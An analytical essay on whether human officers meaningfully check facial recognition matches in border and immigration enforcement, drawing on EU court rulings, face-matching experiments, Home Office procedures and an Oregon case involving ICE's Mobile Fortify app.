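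The court was concerned that companies could otherwise divide a decision between them and escape the rules. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't have the information. Border authorities can divide their work in a similar way, with one running the search and an officer from another acting on the result without being able to explain it. If that officer's agency detains almost everyone the search identifies, then under the reasoning in SCHUFA the match might already be the decision.

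The ruling is difficult to apply to identity matches. The case concerned credit scoring, which everyone involved accepted was profiling, while an agency could argue that a match only identifies someone and doesn't evaluate anything about them. That argument isn't conclusive, because Article 22 covers automated processing "including" profiling, so it isn't limited to profiling. The CJEU also relied on the division of work between two organisations. If one agency runs the search and makes the arrest, it can explain both, so the gap in legal protection that worried the court is smaller.

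The CJEU never decided how much a bank employee would have to do for a refusal to count as a human decision. It didn't need to, because it found that the decision was made at an earlier stage, where no human was involved. A commentary on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) also notes that the CJEU accepted the German court's description of how heavily banks relied on the scores. A court considering a border match would need its own evidence of what officers do with the results.

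If a match is itself an automated decision, the detention may still be lawful, provided that a law authorises the decision and contains the required safeguards. But the detained person could then ask the body that produced the match to explain it, even if a different body carried out the detention.

### Ligue des droits humains: what a review must include

The CJEU said more about the human reviewer in its other judgment. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, had challenged rules based on the EU's Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive. Airlines send booking data to a national passenger information unit, which automatically compares it with databases of wanted people and with criteria meant to pick out suspicious travel. If the computer finds a match, someone at the unit must review it individually before passing it to the police or another authority. That authority may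 not base a decision that harms or significantly affects the passenger solely on the automated result.

In its 2022 judgment, the CJEU upheld the system but interpreted the directive strictly. Human review has to meet several requirements:

- The unit must have enough staff and resources to carry it out.
- Reviewers need clear, objective criteria for deciding whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime.
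- If the review produces no reasonable suspicion, the unit must not pass the match on.
- The unit must document the review so that others can check whether it was lawful.
- The authority that receives the match must give preference to the human reviewer's result over the computer's.

The passenger must also be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, well enough to decide whether to go to court. A judge who hears the case must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision.

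The court gave error rates as one reason for these requirements. It stated that in 2018 and 2019, individual review showed the automated match to be wrong for at least five out of six people identified. This figure covers only the people the system flagged, who were a minority of all passengers. It also combines database comparisons with the travel criteria, so it isn't a false match rate for names or faces. A match could be wrong because the passenger was someone else or because the right passenger turned out to be of no interest.

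The evidence for the figure is also indirect, because the CJEU took it from an adviser's opinion, which drew on a 2020 European Commission working document. A match counted as wrong if the reviewer rejected it, so the figure leaves out wrong matches that reviewers accepted and may include correct ones that they rejected. Still, it suggests that the reviews made a difference. Reviewers cleared at least 500 of every 600 people flagged, and an officer who accepted every match would have passed those 500 or more people on to the police.

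The digital rights network EDRi argues in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* that this high error rate should have been ample evidence that the automated analysis was unsuitable, and objects that the court accepted the analysis because a manual review followed. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court never specified how many false positives would make a system disproportionate. These objections have some force, because if a human check can justify almost any error rate, an agency has less reason to improve its software, and the reviewers have to clear the people it wrongly flags.

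The CJEU's judgment did place one limit on the software. It ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own assessment criteria without human review, partly because it might be impossible to understand why such a system had flagged someone, which could make human review redundant. This probably doesn't rule out ordinary face recognition, even within the PNR system, since a supplier usually fixes the algorithm before an agency uses it. An officer can also compare two faces without knowing how the software reached its score. But the officer can't find out which features the software relied on, which might be the most useful thing to know when dealing with a close lookalike.

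### An officer who accepts every match

If a border officer and most of their colleagues accept every match, their reviews would probably fail the standard in *Ligue des droits humains*. They have applied no criteria that could lead to a rejection, and have reached no independent result that anyone could prefer to the computer's. The judgment directly governs only passenger data, but a lawyer could argue by analogy that reviews of face matches should meet similar standards, particularly when a match leads to detention.

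Under SCHUFA, the officer's habit could help show that the match determines the outcome and is therefore itself the decision. This argument is strongest if another body supplied the match. Britain's test leads to a similar result more directly, because involvement that never affects the decision is hard to call meaningful. The AI Act demands less here. A system could meet all the Act's requirements for suppliers even if officers never used their power to override it, although an agency that knew of the problem might be failing in its own duty to assign competent people.

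However, an officer who has accepted every match so far may have seen only correct ones. With the illustrative figures for the port cameras in the previous section, 91% of alerts are right when the watchlist is short and 50% when it is ten times as long. If alerts are independent, the chance that 20 in a row are correct is 0.91^20, or about 15%, with the short list and 0.5^20, or about one in a million, with the long one. Twenty acceptances in a row would therefore be unremarkable with the short list, but with the long one they would almost certainly include some false matches.

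A court would therefore need to know how often officers reject matches and how often the matches are wrong. The German court in SCHUFA could describe how banks generally treated low scores. But a detained person can describe only their own case, and may not know that it involved a match. Usually only the agency could have counted the rejections, and a low count would weaken its claim that its officers make the decisions.

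## How often people catch a wrong match

An agency could test how well its officers check matches by slipping known false ones into their work, but most public evidence comes from experiments in which researchers know which photographs show different people. Participants usually noticed when two good photographs didn't match. They did much worse when they had to choose from a list of lookalikes, and they accepted more false matches if they had already seen a computer's answer.

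### Comparing one face with one photograph

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 officers in the Sydney passport office. Students acted as applicants, and the officers had ten seconds to decide whether a photograph on a laptop showed the student or a lookalike. They wrongly rejected 6% of the genuine photographs and accepted 14% of those of lookalikes.

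In some ways this task was easier than real passport work. The photographs were only days old, and the researchers picked each lookalike from just 17 students of the same sex rather than from millions of records. Officers with long service, some with over twenty years, were no more accurate than recent recruits. On a standard face-matching test, the officers scored 79%, compared with 81% for the general population.

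A more recent experiment used mistakes made by commercial software. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, ran four algorithms on photographs of about 2,000 people and selected pairs of different people whom the algorithms scored as similar. They then showed 12 pairs to each of 801 untrained volunteers, nine of different people and three of the same person. The share of false matches that volunteers accepted depended on how strict a threshold the pair could pass:

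- Volunteers accepted 8.5% of pairs that would pass only a fairly loose threshold, one that allows between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 false matches.
- They accepted 21% of pairs that would pass a strict threshold, one that allows between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

When an agency tightens its match threshold, its reviewers catch a smaller share of the remaining false matches. The stricter setting still protects people better overall, because it produces about a hundredth as many false matches. Even if reviewers accept two and a half times as large a share of them, only about one-fortieth as many get through. But most of the protection then comes from the software, and reviewers contribute less than before.

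The four algorithms were about equally accurate, but at the strictest settings, the share of mistakes that volunteers accepted was nearly twice as high for one algorithm as for another. An agency that considers only accuracy could therefore buy software whose mistakes its officers find unusually hard to spot.

It's unclear whether border officers would do better or worse than these volunteers. The researchers chose the most similar pairs in each range, which made the task harder, but the volunteers had excellent photographs, no time limit and no computer-suggested answer. Three-quarters of their pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged them to answer "different". They also rejected a third of the true matches, so some of their success with false ones came from general caution.

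### Choosing from a list of lookalikes

Some systems return a list of candidates, and a person decides which, if any, is right. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) reproduced this task with real passport photographs in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. For each applicant, commercial software searched more than a million passport images and returned the eight most similar. Half the lists included an older photograph of the applicant, and the rest contained only strangers. Participants had 18 seconds for each list.

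The researchers tested 24 passport officers who used the software at work, 48 students and members of the public, and 7 specialist facial examiners. The officers and the untrained group both got 48% of the lists right, and the examiners got 69%. These figures combine two kinds of list, and the lists made up entirely of strangers matter most for wrongful detention. Carragher and Hancock (2022) report in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* that participants in the 2015 study correctly rejected only 45% of those lists and picked out a stranger from the rest.

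This was much harder than comparing two photographs, probably mainly because the software had searched a million faces for the ones most easily confused with the applicant. In an older experiment, where the researchers put together the line-ups themselves, people made errors only 30% of the time. Age was also part of the difficulty, since some of the passport photographs were about ten years apart. But ageing can only make the right person harder to recognise, and participants did just as badly when that person wasn't in the line-up.

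The software in the 2015 study is now old, and a modern algorithm would find the right person more reliably. But if that person isn't in the database, it may return strangers who look more like them. Edakoth and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Clothier and colleagues in which newer algorithms made the comparison harder for people.

*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) describes an experiment in which Australian government face examiners reviewed lists of 10, 50 or 100 candidates. With longer lists, they chose the wrong person more often and found the right person less often. Police lists can be even longer. The search that led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Michigan returned 243 candidates, and the examiner chose the one the software had ranked ninth.

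### When the computer answers first

An officer who receives an alert already knows that the software has matched the two faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how this kind of knowledge affects people's judgment. They asked 376 volunteers to rate how certain they were that pairs of photographs showed the same person. Some volunteers saw only the photographs. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to a computer or to another human. Each pair carried the "same" label for half of these volunteers and the "different" label for the rest.

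| Label shown with the pair | False matches accepted | True matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |

The labels changed how much similarity volunteers needed before they would answer "same". Volunteers with labels could still tell the pairs apart about as well as volunteers without them, so the data didn't support the obvious explanation that people stop looking carefully once they have an answer. This shift is a form of automation bias, but a reminder to look closely might not cure it. The labels had almost the same effect when volunteers thought they came from a human, so a second officer who knows the first officer's decision may be biased in the same way.

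The labels in that experiment were right only half the time, and real systems do far better. Carragher and Hancock therefore simulated much more accurate systems in five experiments with members of the public. In the first, participants judged 84 pairs alone and then 84 with help from a system they knew was right 97.6% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 75% to 83%. They would have scored 97.6% by always agreeing with the system, so they must have overruled many correct answers.

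But a border agency needs the officer for the rare occasions when the software is wrong, and in those cases the participants did worse with the software's help than without it. When the system wrongly labelled two different people as the same, accuracy on those pairs fell by about 15 percentage points. In the last experiment, the researchers made the system give wrong answers on pairs that at least about nine in ten people get right on their own, and accuracy on these fell too.

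The participants didn't follow the computer blindly, since a system that was right only 55% of the time had no measurable effect on their accuracy, even when the researchers told them merely that it would be right on "most" trials. People seem able to notice over many trials that a system is bad, but not to tell when a good one has made a mistake. Adding a similarity score to the system's answer made no difference.

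In an earlier study, *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018), the system marked some pairs of faces as unresolved. When these pairs showed different people, participants recognised this only 40% to 69% of the time, a much poorer result than the Sydney officers achieved. They generally did even worse when the system gave the wrong answer instead of marking the pair as unresolved.

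#### Would it help to judge first?

One possible remedy is to hide the computer's answer until the officer has decided. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) suggest this in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, after finding that people still performed worse than the algorithm even with its help. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) used this order in an experiment with 129 participants, reported in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. Participants saw each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds, gave an answer, saw the system's answer, and then gave a final one.

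Average accuracy rose from 65% to 79%, while the system alone scored 92%. But when the system was wrong, participants gave up a correct answer on 33% of the pairs where they had first called it a guess, and on 7% where they had answered "definitely". Judging first therefore doesn't remove the system's influence, but it does give the agency a record of what the officer thought beforehand.

Participants who had only two seconds changed their answers more often than those who had ten. The researchers also expected them to accept more of the system's errors, but found no significant difference. The system made only two errors at each time limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

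The rest of the file can have a similar effect. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 people to compare a photograph of a supposed criminal with three candidates. One candidate, chosen at random, had a high confidence score in one task and a suspicious background in another. In both tasks, participants rated that candidate's face as the most similar, and they most often misidentified the candidate with the suspicious background. An officer who reads about a deportation order or a conviction in an immigration file before looking at the photographs may see a stronger resemblance because of something another person did.

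### Why practice doesn't fix it

The Australian officers who checked candidate lists reviewed about 60 a day, yet scored no better than students. In the 2014 study, White and colleagues suggest that lack of feedback is one reason. Passport officers rarely learn whether a decision was right, and because almost everyone recognises familiar faces easily, they may not realise how hard unfamiliar ones are. An officer who accepts a false match at a border might learn of the mistake only if the person proves it, perhaps weeks later and to somebody else. An officer who rejects a true match does not usually find out either.

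In laboratory work cited in the 2015 study, participants missed more mismatches when only 10% of pairs showed different people than when mismatches were common. Software may partly compensate for this. *Automated face recognition assists with low prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, 2024) also used a rate of 10% and found that face recognition helped people with the rare mismatches, though it could also bias them.

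This probably makes the human check weakest where the software is usually right. At a passport desk, nearly every traveller is the person in the photograph, so officers get used to accepting matches. When a camera checks faces against a large watchlist, half the alerts or more may be false, which gives officers regular practice at rejecting them. Better software could therefore reduce the number of people wrongly stopped while making it harder for each of them to convince an officer of the mistake.

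### Examiners and super-recognisers

In the 2015 study, individual passport staff scored anywhere from 20% to 85%. The examiners did better because they chose fewer strangers, though they missed the right person about as often as everyone else. Avoiding false matches is the more useful skill for someone at risk of wrongful detention, but the study included only seven examiners and didn't show whether training had made them better or whether good face-matchers had tended to become examiners.

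*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) compared examiners with seven super-recognisers, people with an unusual natural ability to recognise faces. On a difficult test with single pairs, the super-recognisers scored 97%, the examiners 90% and students 82%. On the candidate lists, the scores were 76%, 69% and 46%, so even the best group got about a quarter of the lists wrong. The gaps between super-recognisers and examiners were too small to be statistically significant in groups of this size.

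The size of the super-recognisers' advantage remains unsettled. *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how to identify super-recognisers, whose scores vary a lot between tests. They may also be open to the same influences as everyone else. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) says that pressure to solve a case or knowledge of a colleague's decision could affect them, and that nobody had previously studied this.

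Agencies could still gain a lot by testing staff before giving them this work, since a test costs little and years of experience seem to add almost nothing to accuracy. White and colleagues recommended this in 2014 because some officers made no errors while others scored below 70% on tasks where guessing would give 50%. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that people who did best with a computer's help tended to be those who were already good without it.

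### How much a second reviewer adds

Two people who judge separately can do better than one. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) took ratings from 73 people who had each judged the same 84 pairs alone, and averaged them two people at a time. The average was usually more accurate than the better of the two people if they had similar ability, but often less accurate if one was much worse.

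The same rule applied when the researchers averaged a person's ratings with an algorithm's scores. On their scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the algorithm scored 0.947, and averaging in the ratings of a person who scored as low as about 0.855 could still improve the result. Carragher and Hancock, using pairs drawn from the same face test, found instead that people's decisions with the computer's help were less accurate than the computer alone. The results probably differ because Phillips and colleagues used a formula to combine independent ratings, whereas Carragher and Hancock's participants saw the computer's answer and then made the final decision. The more accurate method may be legally awkward, because an agency could hardly say that an officer made the final decision if a formula produced it.

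Agencies that use two reviewers more often require both to accept a match. Suppose that software returns 100 false candidates and that each reviewer accepts a share *p* of them. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, both will accept p² of the candidates. If their mistakes have a correlation *r*, both will accept:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

For example, if each reviewer accepts 21% of the wrong matches and the correlation between their decisions is 0.5, about 13 of the 100 get past both (0.044 + 0.5 × 0.166 = 0.127). The table applies this calculation to error rates from the experiments.

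| Measured error rate | Survive one reviewer | Survive two, independent | Survive two, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% (volunteers, loose threshold) | 8.5 | 0.7 | 4.6 |
| 14% (passport officers, live faces) | 14 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 21% (volunteers, strict threshold) | 21 | 4.4 | 12.7 |
| 25% (volunteers shown the label "same") | 25 | 6.3 | 15.6 |

The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, but some correlation is almost certain. Howard and colleagues cite an experiment in which people working in pairs did no better than the better partner, or worse than independent errors would predict.

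Reviewers' mistakes can be correlated even if they never meet, because some lookalikes fool nearly everyone. Suppose 50 of the 100 candidates are close lookalikes, which each reviewer accepts 40% of the time, and the other 50 are easy cases, which each reviewer accepts 2% of the time. One reviewer would accept 21 candidates on average, as in the third row. Two reviewers working separately would both accept about eight, nearly twice the 4.4 in the table. Nearly all of those eight would be close lookalikes, so a third reviewer would accept about 40% of them too.

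Requiring a second reviewer to agree would also make the agency miss more true matches. Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers accepted 67% of true matches, so two of them working independently would both accept only about 45%. An agency that wants to catch wanted people may find that too low. Letting the second reviewer see the first answer would raise the figure, but it would also remove much of the protection against wrong matches.

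The chance that a match is wrong after an officer has accepted it also depends on how many alerts were false to begin with, so these figures alone don't give it. If half the alerts are false and the officer performs like the volunteers at the strict threshold, about 24% of the accepted matches will be false. With two independent reviewers, the share falls to about 9%.

### What ICE officers did with a risk score

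The people in all these experiments had no stake in the result, and their employers weren't pushing them towards one answer. Some evidence from real detention decisions comes from ICE's Risk Classification Assessment. This software scores the risk that someone ICE has already arrested will abscond or endanger the public, and recommends whether to detain or release them. An officer then makes the decision. Because the software doesn't identify anyone, this evidence shows something about how officers use a recommendation, but not how well they spot a false match.

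DHS adopted the tool in 2012. It was supposed to reduce detention by limiting it to people who posed a risk (Koulish and Evans, *Punishing with Impunity*, 2022). Evans and Koulish were the first researchers to obtain the algorithm and publish how it worked (*Manipulating Risk*, 2020). At the time, ICE was detaining more than 350,000 people a year.

Officers could disagree with the tool in either direction. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2021) compares how often they dissented from low-risk and high-risk scores. It uses the term "punitive bias" for more frequent dissent from low scores, which presumably means detaining people whom the software would have released. A 2019 draft by Koulish and Calvo, covering 2012 to 2016, reports that the bias changed with officers' caseloads and with the mix of risks at each processing centre, so officers could respond differently to the same score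 depending on where and when they read it. The published article adds that officers' dissent influenced later versions of the scoring rules, which became more punitive.

Overruling a risk score may lead to a person's detention, whereas overruling a face match helps the person matched, so a human decision protects people only if the officer is inclined to use it for their benefit.

ICE later stopped the tool from recommending release. According to a Berkeley Technology Law Journal podcast, this happened in 2018 and gave supervisors more discretion. *Risk assessment as policy*, which studies a change to the tool in 2017, concludes that ICE's managers were able to change how officers behaved. If officers had been weighing each case for themselves, a new default should have made little difference. In 2020, in *Velesaca v. Decker*, a federal judge ordered ICE's New York office to stop what the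 plaintiffs called its "no-release policy" and to consider each case individually.

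## How officers use matches in the field

An officer's check can change what happens to a wrongly matched person only if four conditions hold:

- The officer has some evidence that doesn't come from the match, such as a travel document or a set of fingerprints.
- The officer has the time and skill to weigh that evidence.
- The officer has the authority to reject the match.
- The officer doesn't pay a price for rejecting it.

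If one of these conditions fails, meeting the others may help little. Suppose software returns 100 false matches and officers recognise 79 of them as false, as the volunteers in the strict-threshold experiment did. If the officers act on every doubt, 21 people remain at risk of detention. If they fear a reprimand and act on only half of their doubts, about 60 do. Training them to recognise 95 of the false matches would still leave more than 50 people at risk, so removing the threat of a reprimand would help much more than the training.

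The Home Office's live cameras and the phone app that US immigration agents carry both leave the decision to an officer. On paper, the British procedure meets most of the conditions, at least at ports. The American app meets fewer of them. Testimony from Oregon describes what an agent did with two results he wasn't sure about.

### From an alert to a conversation

The Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026) set out who did what in the port deployments that began at Holyhead:

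1. A senior official authorises the deployment and confirms that the threshold will be above 0.64. Staff load the watchlist no more than 24 hours before the start.
2. The software raises an alert.
3. A police officer, who runs the equipment, reviews the images. If they appear to match, the police officer refers the alert to an immigration officer.
4. The immigration officer reviews the alert too and, if they agree, sends a description of the person to a colleague.
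5. The colleague approaches the passenger, establishes their identity, nationality and immigration status, and decides what to do.

A police officer and then an immigration officer review the match before anyone approaches the passenger. This protects the passenger less than two independent checks would, because the immigration officer sees only the alerts that the police officer has accepted. In the laboratory, people were more inclined to judge two faces the same when they believed another person had done so.

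The colleague who approaches the passenger has better evidence than either reviewer, because ferry passengers can usually produce some travel document, answer questions about their journey and say where they live. But the cameras at the ports were used largely to find people returning in breach of a deportation order, who might well travel on false papers. An innocent passenger whose genuine passport shows a different name from the matched record can therefore look much like a deportee with a forged one, and the passport may make the officer more suspicious.

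Fingerprints could often settle whether the passenger is the deported person. *Identity management* (2026), the guidance for immigration officers on establishing who someone is, allows them to take a facial image and up to ten fingerprints. If the deported person's prints are on file, comparing them with the passenger's gives the officer evidence that doesn't depend on the two faces looking alike. The comparison wouldn't help if a clerk had put the passenger's own prints in the wrong file.

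The handover in step 4 can also cause errors unrelated to the software. Two reviewers can correctly match a man in a dark coat to the watchlist, and their colleague can then stop a different man in a dark coat. The match is correct and the record may be too, but neither concerns the man being questioned. An officer with the watchlist photograph could notice the mistake quickly, while one with only a description would have to discover it by asking questions.

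### Who has "full control"

The February 2026 version of Immigration Enforcement's policy describes the operator as "retaining full control and making the decision on whether to act". But the operating procedures from the same month say that the engagement officer, who deals with the person, must always make the final decision on whether to approach, even if the operator supports doing so. A footnote adds that the operator shouldn't make this decision for the engagement officer. The policy's own glossary matches the footnote, defining adjudication as an assessment by the engagement officer, with the operator's help if needed.

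"Full control" may mean only that the software never acts by itself, which would be true whichever officer decides. But the wording matters if the wrong person is stopped, because the engagement officer could cite the policy to say that the operator made the decision, and the operator could cite the procedures to say that the engagement officer did. In the port deployments the operator was also a police officer, so the policy, read literally, gives full control of an immigration stop to someone who doesn't work for the Home Office.

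The procedures are much clearer about the authority to reject a match. An alert must never automatically lead to a stop. The operator must report concerns about the system's performance to the commander on the ground, who can end the deployment.

It is harder to judge whether officers feel free to use their authority to reject a match. An officer who lets a deported person into the country could be embarrassed if others discover the mistake later, while briefly stopping an innocent passenger mostly inconveniences the passenger. An officer might therefore prefer to stop someone in a doubtful case, even if the agency never punishes anyone for rejecting a match.

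#### Arrest first, check afterwards

The Home Office tells officers to make enough further enquiries to satisfy themselves that they have grounds to arrest or detain someone. It allows an exception when a person is "non-compliant" and the officer honestly believes that an arrest can't wait. The officer must then make those enquiries as soon as is reasonably practicable, so that the decision is reviewed without unnecessary delay.

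Officers need some rule of this kind because a wanted person may run. But a wrongly matched person also has reasons to be uncooperative. Someone who knows they have done nothing wrong may refuse to answer, argue or try to catch a train, and an officer who trusts the alert could read all of this as a sign of guilt. The officer would then suspect the person because of the match, treat the arrest as urgent because of how the person reacted to it, and get independent evidence only afterwards.

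Two other instructions limit the exception. Failing to confirm one's identity isn't by itself an offence and doesn't necessarily make someone liable to arrest. Avoiding the cameras isn't enough to justify further enquiry.

### What the logs can show

Operators must log every alert, their assessment of it, the decision whether to approach the person, and the outcome. A court that wanted to know whether officers ever reject a match could start with these logs, which would be much more useful than the agency's assurance that its officers make the decisions.

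The logs are less reliable as a measure of how often the software is wrong. Under the Immigration Enforcement definitions, an alert counts as false if the operator decides that the two images show different people, or if officers establish this after speaking to the person. The false alert rate therefore depends on staff noticing the error. Suppose the software wrongly matches ten passers-by. The operator dismisses six of the alerts, and officers approach the other four people and clear three. The log would show nine false alerts and one true one. If officers detained the tenth person and never discovered the mistake, the wrongful detention would count as a correct match and raise the system's recorded accuracy.

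The agency can measure how often the software misses people by putting its own staff on a "Blue Watchlist", sending them past the cameras and counting how many it recognises. To measure how often officers accept a wrong match, the agency could add photographs of people who closely resemble these volunteers to the list and see whether the operator and the engagement officer reject the resulting alerts. This would test the human check directly, using much the same equipment and staff.

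### From the port to the city centre

In February 2026, the watchlists for these cameras covered people with a current deportation order and people wanted for immigration-related crimes. The Home Office later widened the policy in version 2.3, published on 8 October, to include administrative immigration enforcement, which covers breaches of immigration rules that needn't be crimes, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). This version requires restricted watchlists and a specific justification for each use, and forbids enforcement action based solely on an automated alert. IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reports that the department was also considering cameras at transport hubs and public events. The targets could include people who have overstayed a visa,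 according to Tech Times UK's *UK Could Use Facial Recognition Cameras to Identify Visa Overstayers* (2026).

Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, called it "shocking" that the Home Office was quietly preparing such a large expansion. He regards searching for people suspected of administrative breaches as fundamentally different from searching for suspected criminals. His objection is mainly to the surveillance of everyone who walks past, so it would apply even if the cameras never made a mistake.

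Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which campaigns for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, raised an objection more directly related to the officer's check. She pointed to past errors in eVisas, the digital records people use to prove their immigration status, and warned that watchlists drawn from the same databases could flag the wrong people. She wants the Home Office to be open about "how it identifies and corrects errors in its caseworking systems" before it uses the data this way. The Dispute Index adds that Computer Weekly, the trade publication she spoke to, asked the department about this and received no response.

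Her objection is strong because the expansion changes the kind of mistake an officer is likely to encounter. A deportation order is a single formal decision, although a court can cancel it. Whether someone has overstayed is a conclusion drawn from several records, and it may change when the person applies for an extension, wins an appeal or gets a new visa. If one of these records is out of date, the conclusion will be wrong, and the officer can't detect the error by comparing faces.

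The officer also has less information to check a match against in a city centre than at a port. People in Britain don't have to carry identity documents when they go shopping, so a wrongly matched person may be carrying nothing that contradicts the alert. An officer could still ask questions, search Home Office records or take fingerprints, but these checks take longer than reading a passport, and the person has to wait meanwhile.

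#### Manchester, November 2026

Immigration Enforcement and Greater Manchester Police ran their first joint operation with live facial recognition cameras on 25 and 26 November 2026 in Piccadilly Gardens, a busy square in central Manchester. Right to Remain's *How we resisted Immigration Enforcement and police using live facial recognition surveillance* (2026) is an account by campaigners who watched the operation and intervened in several stops. They counted two camera vans, about 10 to 15 police officers and about 8 to 10 immigration officers.

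The observers saw officers receive alerts and then look around the square for the person. Once, officers stopped the wrong person before stopping someone else in a similar black puffer jacket. They evidently realised their mistake, and the alert may have concerned a police suspect rather than an immigration case. Still, this is the handover error described above, in a crowded place where many people dress alike. Even perfectly accurate software would not have prevented it.

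Police also appeared to rely on incorrect or outdated information about people's bail conditions. If the observers are right, those officers had correctly identified people but had wrong information about them, the same problem an immigration officer with an old record faces. In another stop, police treated a young Black man as suspicious after he walked past with his hood up and his face down on a cold day. Under the Home Office's February procedures, choosing to avoid the cameras would not have been enough to justify further enquiry.

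Right to Remain's observers saw no immigration arrests on the first day. The group campaigns against this kind of enforcement, and its account covers only what its observers could see. The account therefore can't show how often officers dismissed alerts at the van, though the operators' logs could.

Outside scrutiny may increase, though perhaps not for every use. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new legislation and an independent watchdog on 4 November. The announcement concerns police use, so in a joint operation like the one in Manchester, the watchdog might oversee the police officer who accepts an alert but not the immigration officer who acts on it.

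### Searches when nothing else has worked

British officers can also try to identify a person from a photograph. Guidance that the Home Office (2026) published for its staff on 28 August governs searches of the department's passport and immigration photographs. Most requests go to specialist teams, but some operational units can search the immigration photographs themselves through IABSWeb, which labels each potential match High, Medium or Low.

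The guidance sensibly tells officers that the score is an indicator and "not definitive", that they must satisfy themselves that there is a match, and that they must confirm their decision with another officer. Staff can use the system only after they have been trained and have shown sufficient skill in facial matching. The skill requirement is valuable because passport staff's performance varied widely in the experiments. The system must also keep a record of searches for audit.

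The second officer may add less than the rule suggests, because an officer who is asked to confirm a colleague's decision already knows what it was. The department could make the second check more useful, without adding staff, by asking that officer to compare the photographs without seeing the first officer's answer or the label.

Before sending a search request to the specialist teams, an officer must confirm that they have tried every other reasonable way to identify the person, including the databases they can already use. This rule protects the privacy of the millions of people in the collection, most of whom have nothing to do with the case, but it also means that officers search faces when they have the least other evidence. If the search returns a stranger who looks like the person, the officer may have no name, document or address that would contradict the match. Officers can address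 this by looking for new evidence after the match, for example by checking whether the matched person was in the country at the time.

### ICE's Mobile Fortify

ICE and CBP agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to scan faces in the street. An agent points a phone at someone, and the app sends the picture to systems that CBP built largely to check travellers at airports and land borders. The app can also capture fingerprints with the phone's camera. If it finds a possible match, the agent may see a name, a date of birth, a nationality, an immigration file number and whether a judge has ordered the person's deportation.

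Before a flight, CBP knows from the airline's passenger list whose faces to expect, so its airport software can compare each traveller with a few hundred people, nearly all of whom are about to appear. An agent who stops someone in the street has no such list. The person may never have crossed a border or applied for a visa, so the databases may not contain their photograph. If they don't, every candidate the software returns will be somebody else.

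Wired reported in February 2026, citing DHS records, that the app can't verify who someone is. It can suggest possible identities, which an agent then has to confirm by other means. The records are consistent on this point with DHS's 2023 directive on face recognition and with guidance from its British counterpart.

ICE officials reportedly gave lawmakers a very different account in 2025. According to Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, they said that an apparent match was a "definitive" determination of someone's immigration status, and that an officer could disregard evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate. Thompson is a critic of the app and was relaying what officials told the committee, so agents' instructions may be more careful.

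If agents do follow a rule that prefers the app's match to a birth certificate, their check can't protect a citizen whom the app has confused with a foreigner. Even if the citizen has the independent evidence the check requires and the agent has time to read it, the rule doesn't let that evidence change the result. The concern behind the rule is reasonable, because a birth certificate has no photograph and an agent can't tell from the paper alone whether it belongs to the person holding it. That would justify further checks, such as calling the office that issued it or comparing fingerprints. It doesn't justify preferring the app, because a face match is incomplete evidence too. It suggests which file belongs to the person but doesn't show whether the file is current.

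### Two names for one woman in Oregon

The best public account of an agent using the app comes from testimony in a federal lawsuit in Oregon. In October 2025, immigration agents stopped a van carrying farmworkers in Woodburn. They detained a woman known in court papers as M.J.M.A., and an agent scanned her face to identify her.

The woman was in handcuffs and looking down, so the agent moved her to get a picture. The app returned the name and photograph of a woman called Maria, and the agent thought this might be her. Agents called out "Maria" to see how she would react, but she didn't respond. The agent scanned her again, and the app returned a different woman. Both names were wrong. The agent considered the second match possible too, but testified that he didn't know.

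The agent had no match score. By his account, the app showed an image, and he had to compare the eyes, nose and mouth himself. Untrained volunteers and passport officers found this task hard even in good conditions, with cooperative subjects who were not in handcuffs. He called out the name to try to get evidence that didn't come from the photograph. Her lack of response counted against the match, but only weakly, since a frightened person might not answer to her own name.

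The second scan gave the agent a much stronger reason for doubt. It matched the same woman to a different identity, so at least one of the results had to be wrong, and he could know this without being good at comparing faces. This error should also have lowered his confidence in the other result, because the app had just matched the same face to a plausible stranger.

DHS has defended Mobile Fortify as a lawful tool, and CBP has said that it applies a deliberately high threshold to matches. Two wrong names in a row are hard to reconcile with a strict threshold. If the app returned a false candidate in only 1 in 1,000 searches, two independent scans would both return one once in a million pairs. The true chance could be far higher here because the scans weren't independent: both showed the same woman in the same bad conditions. Even so, the case suggests either that the threshold was looser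 than CBP's description implies or that it gives much less protection when photographs are poor.

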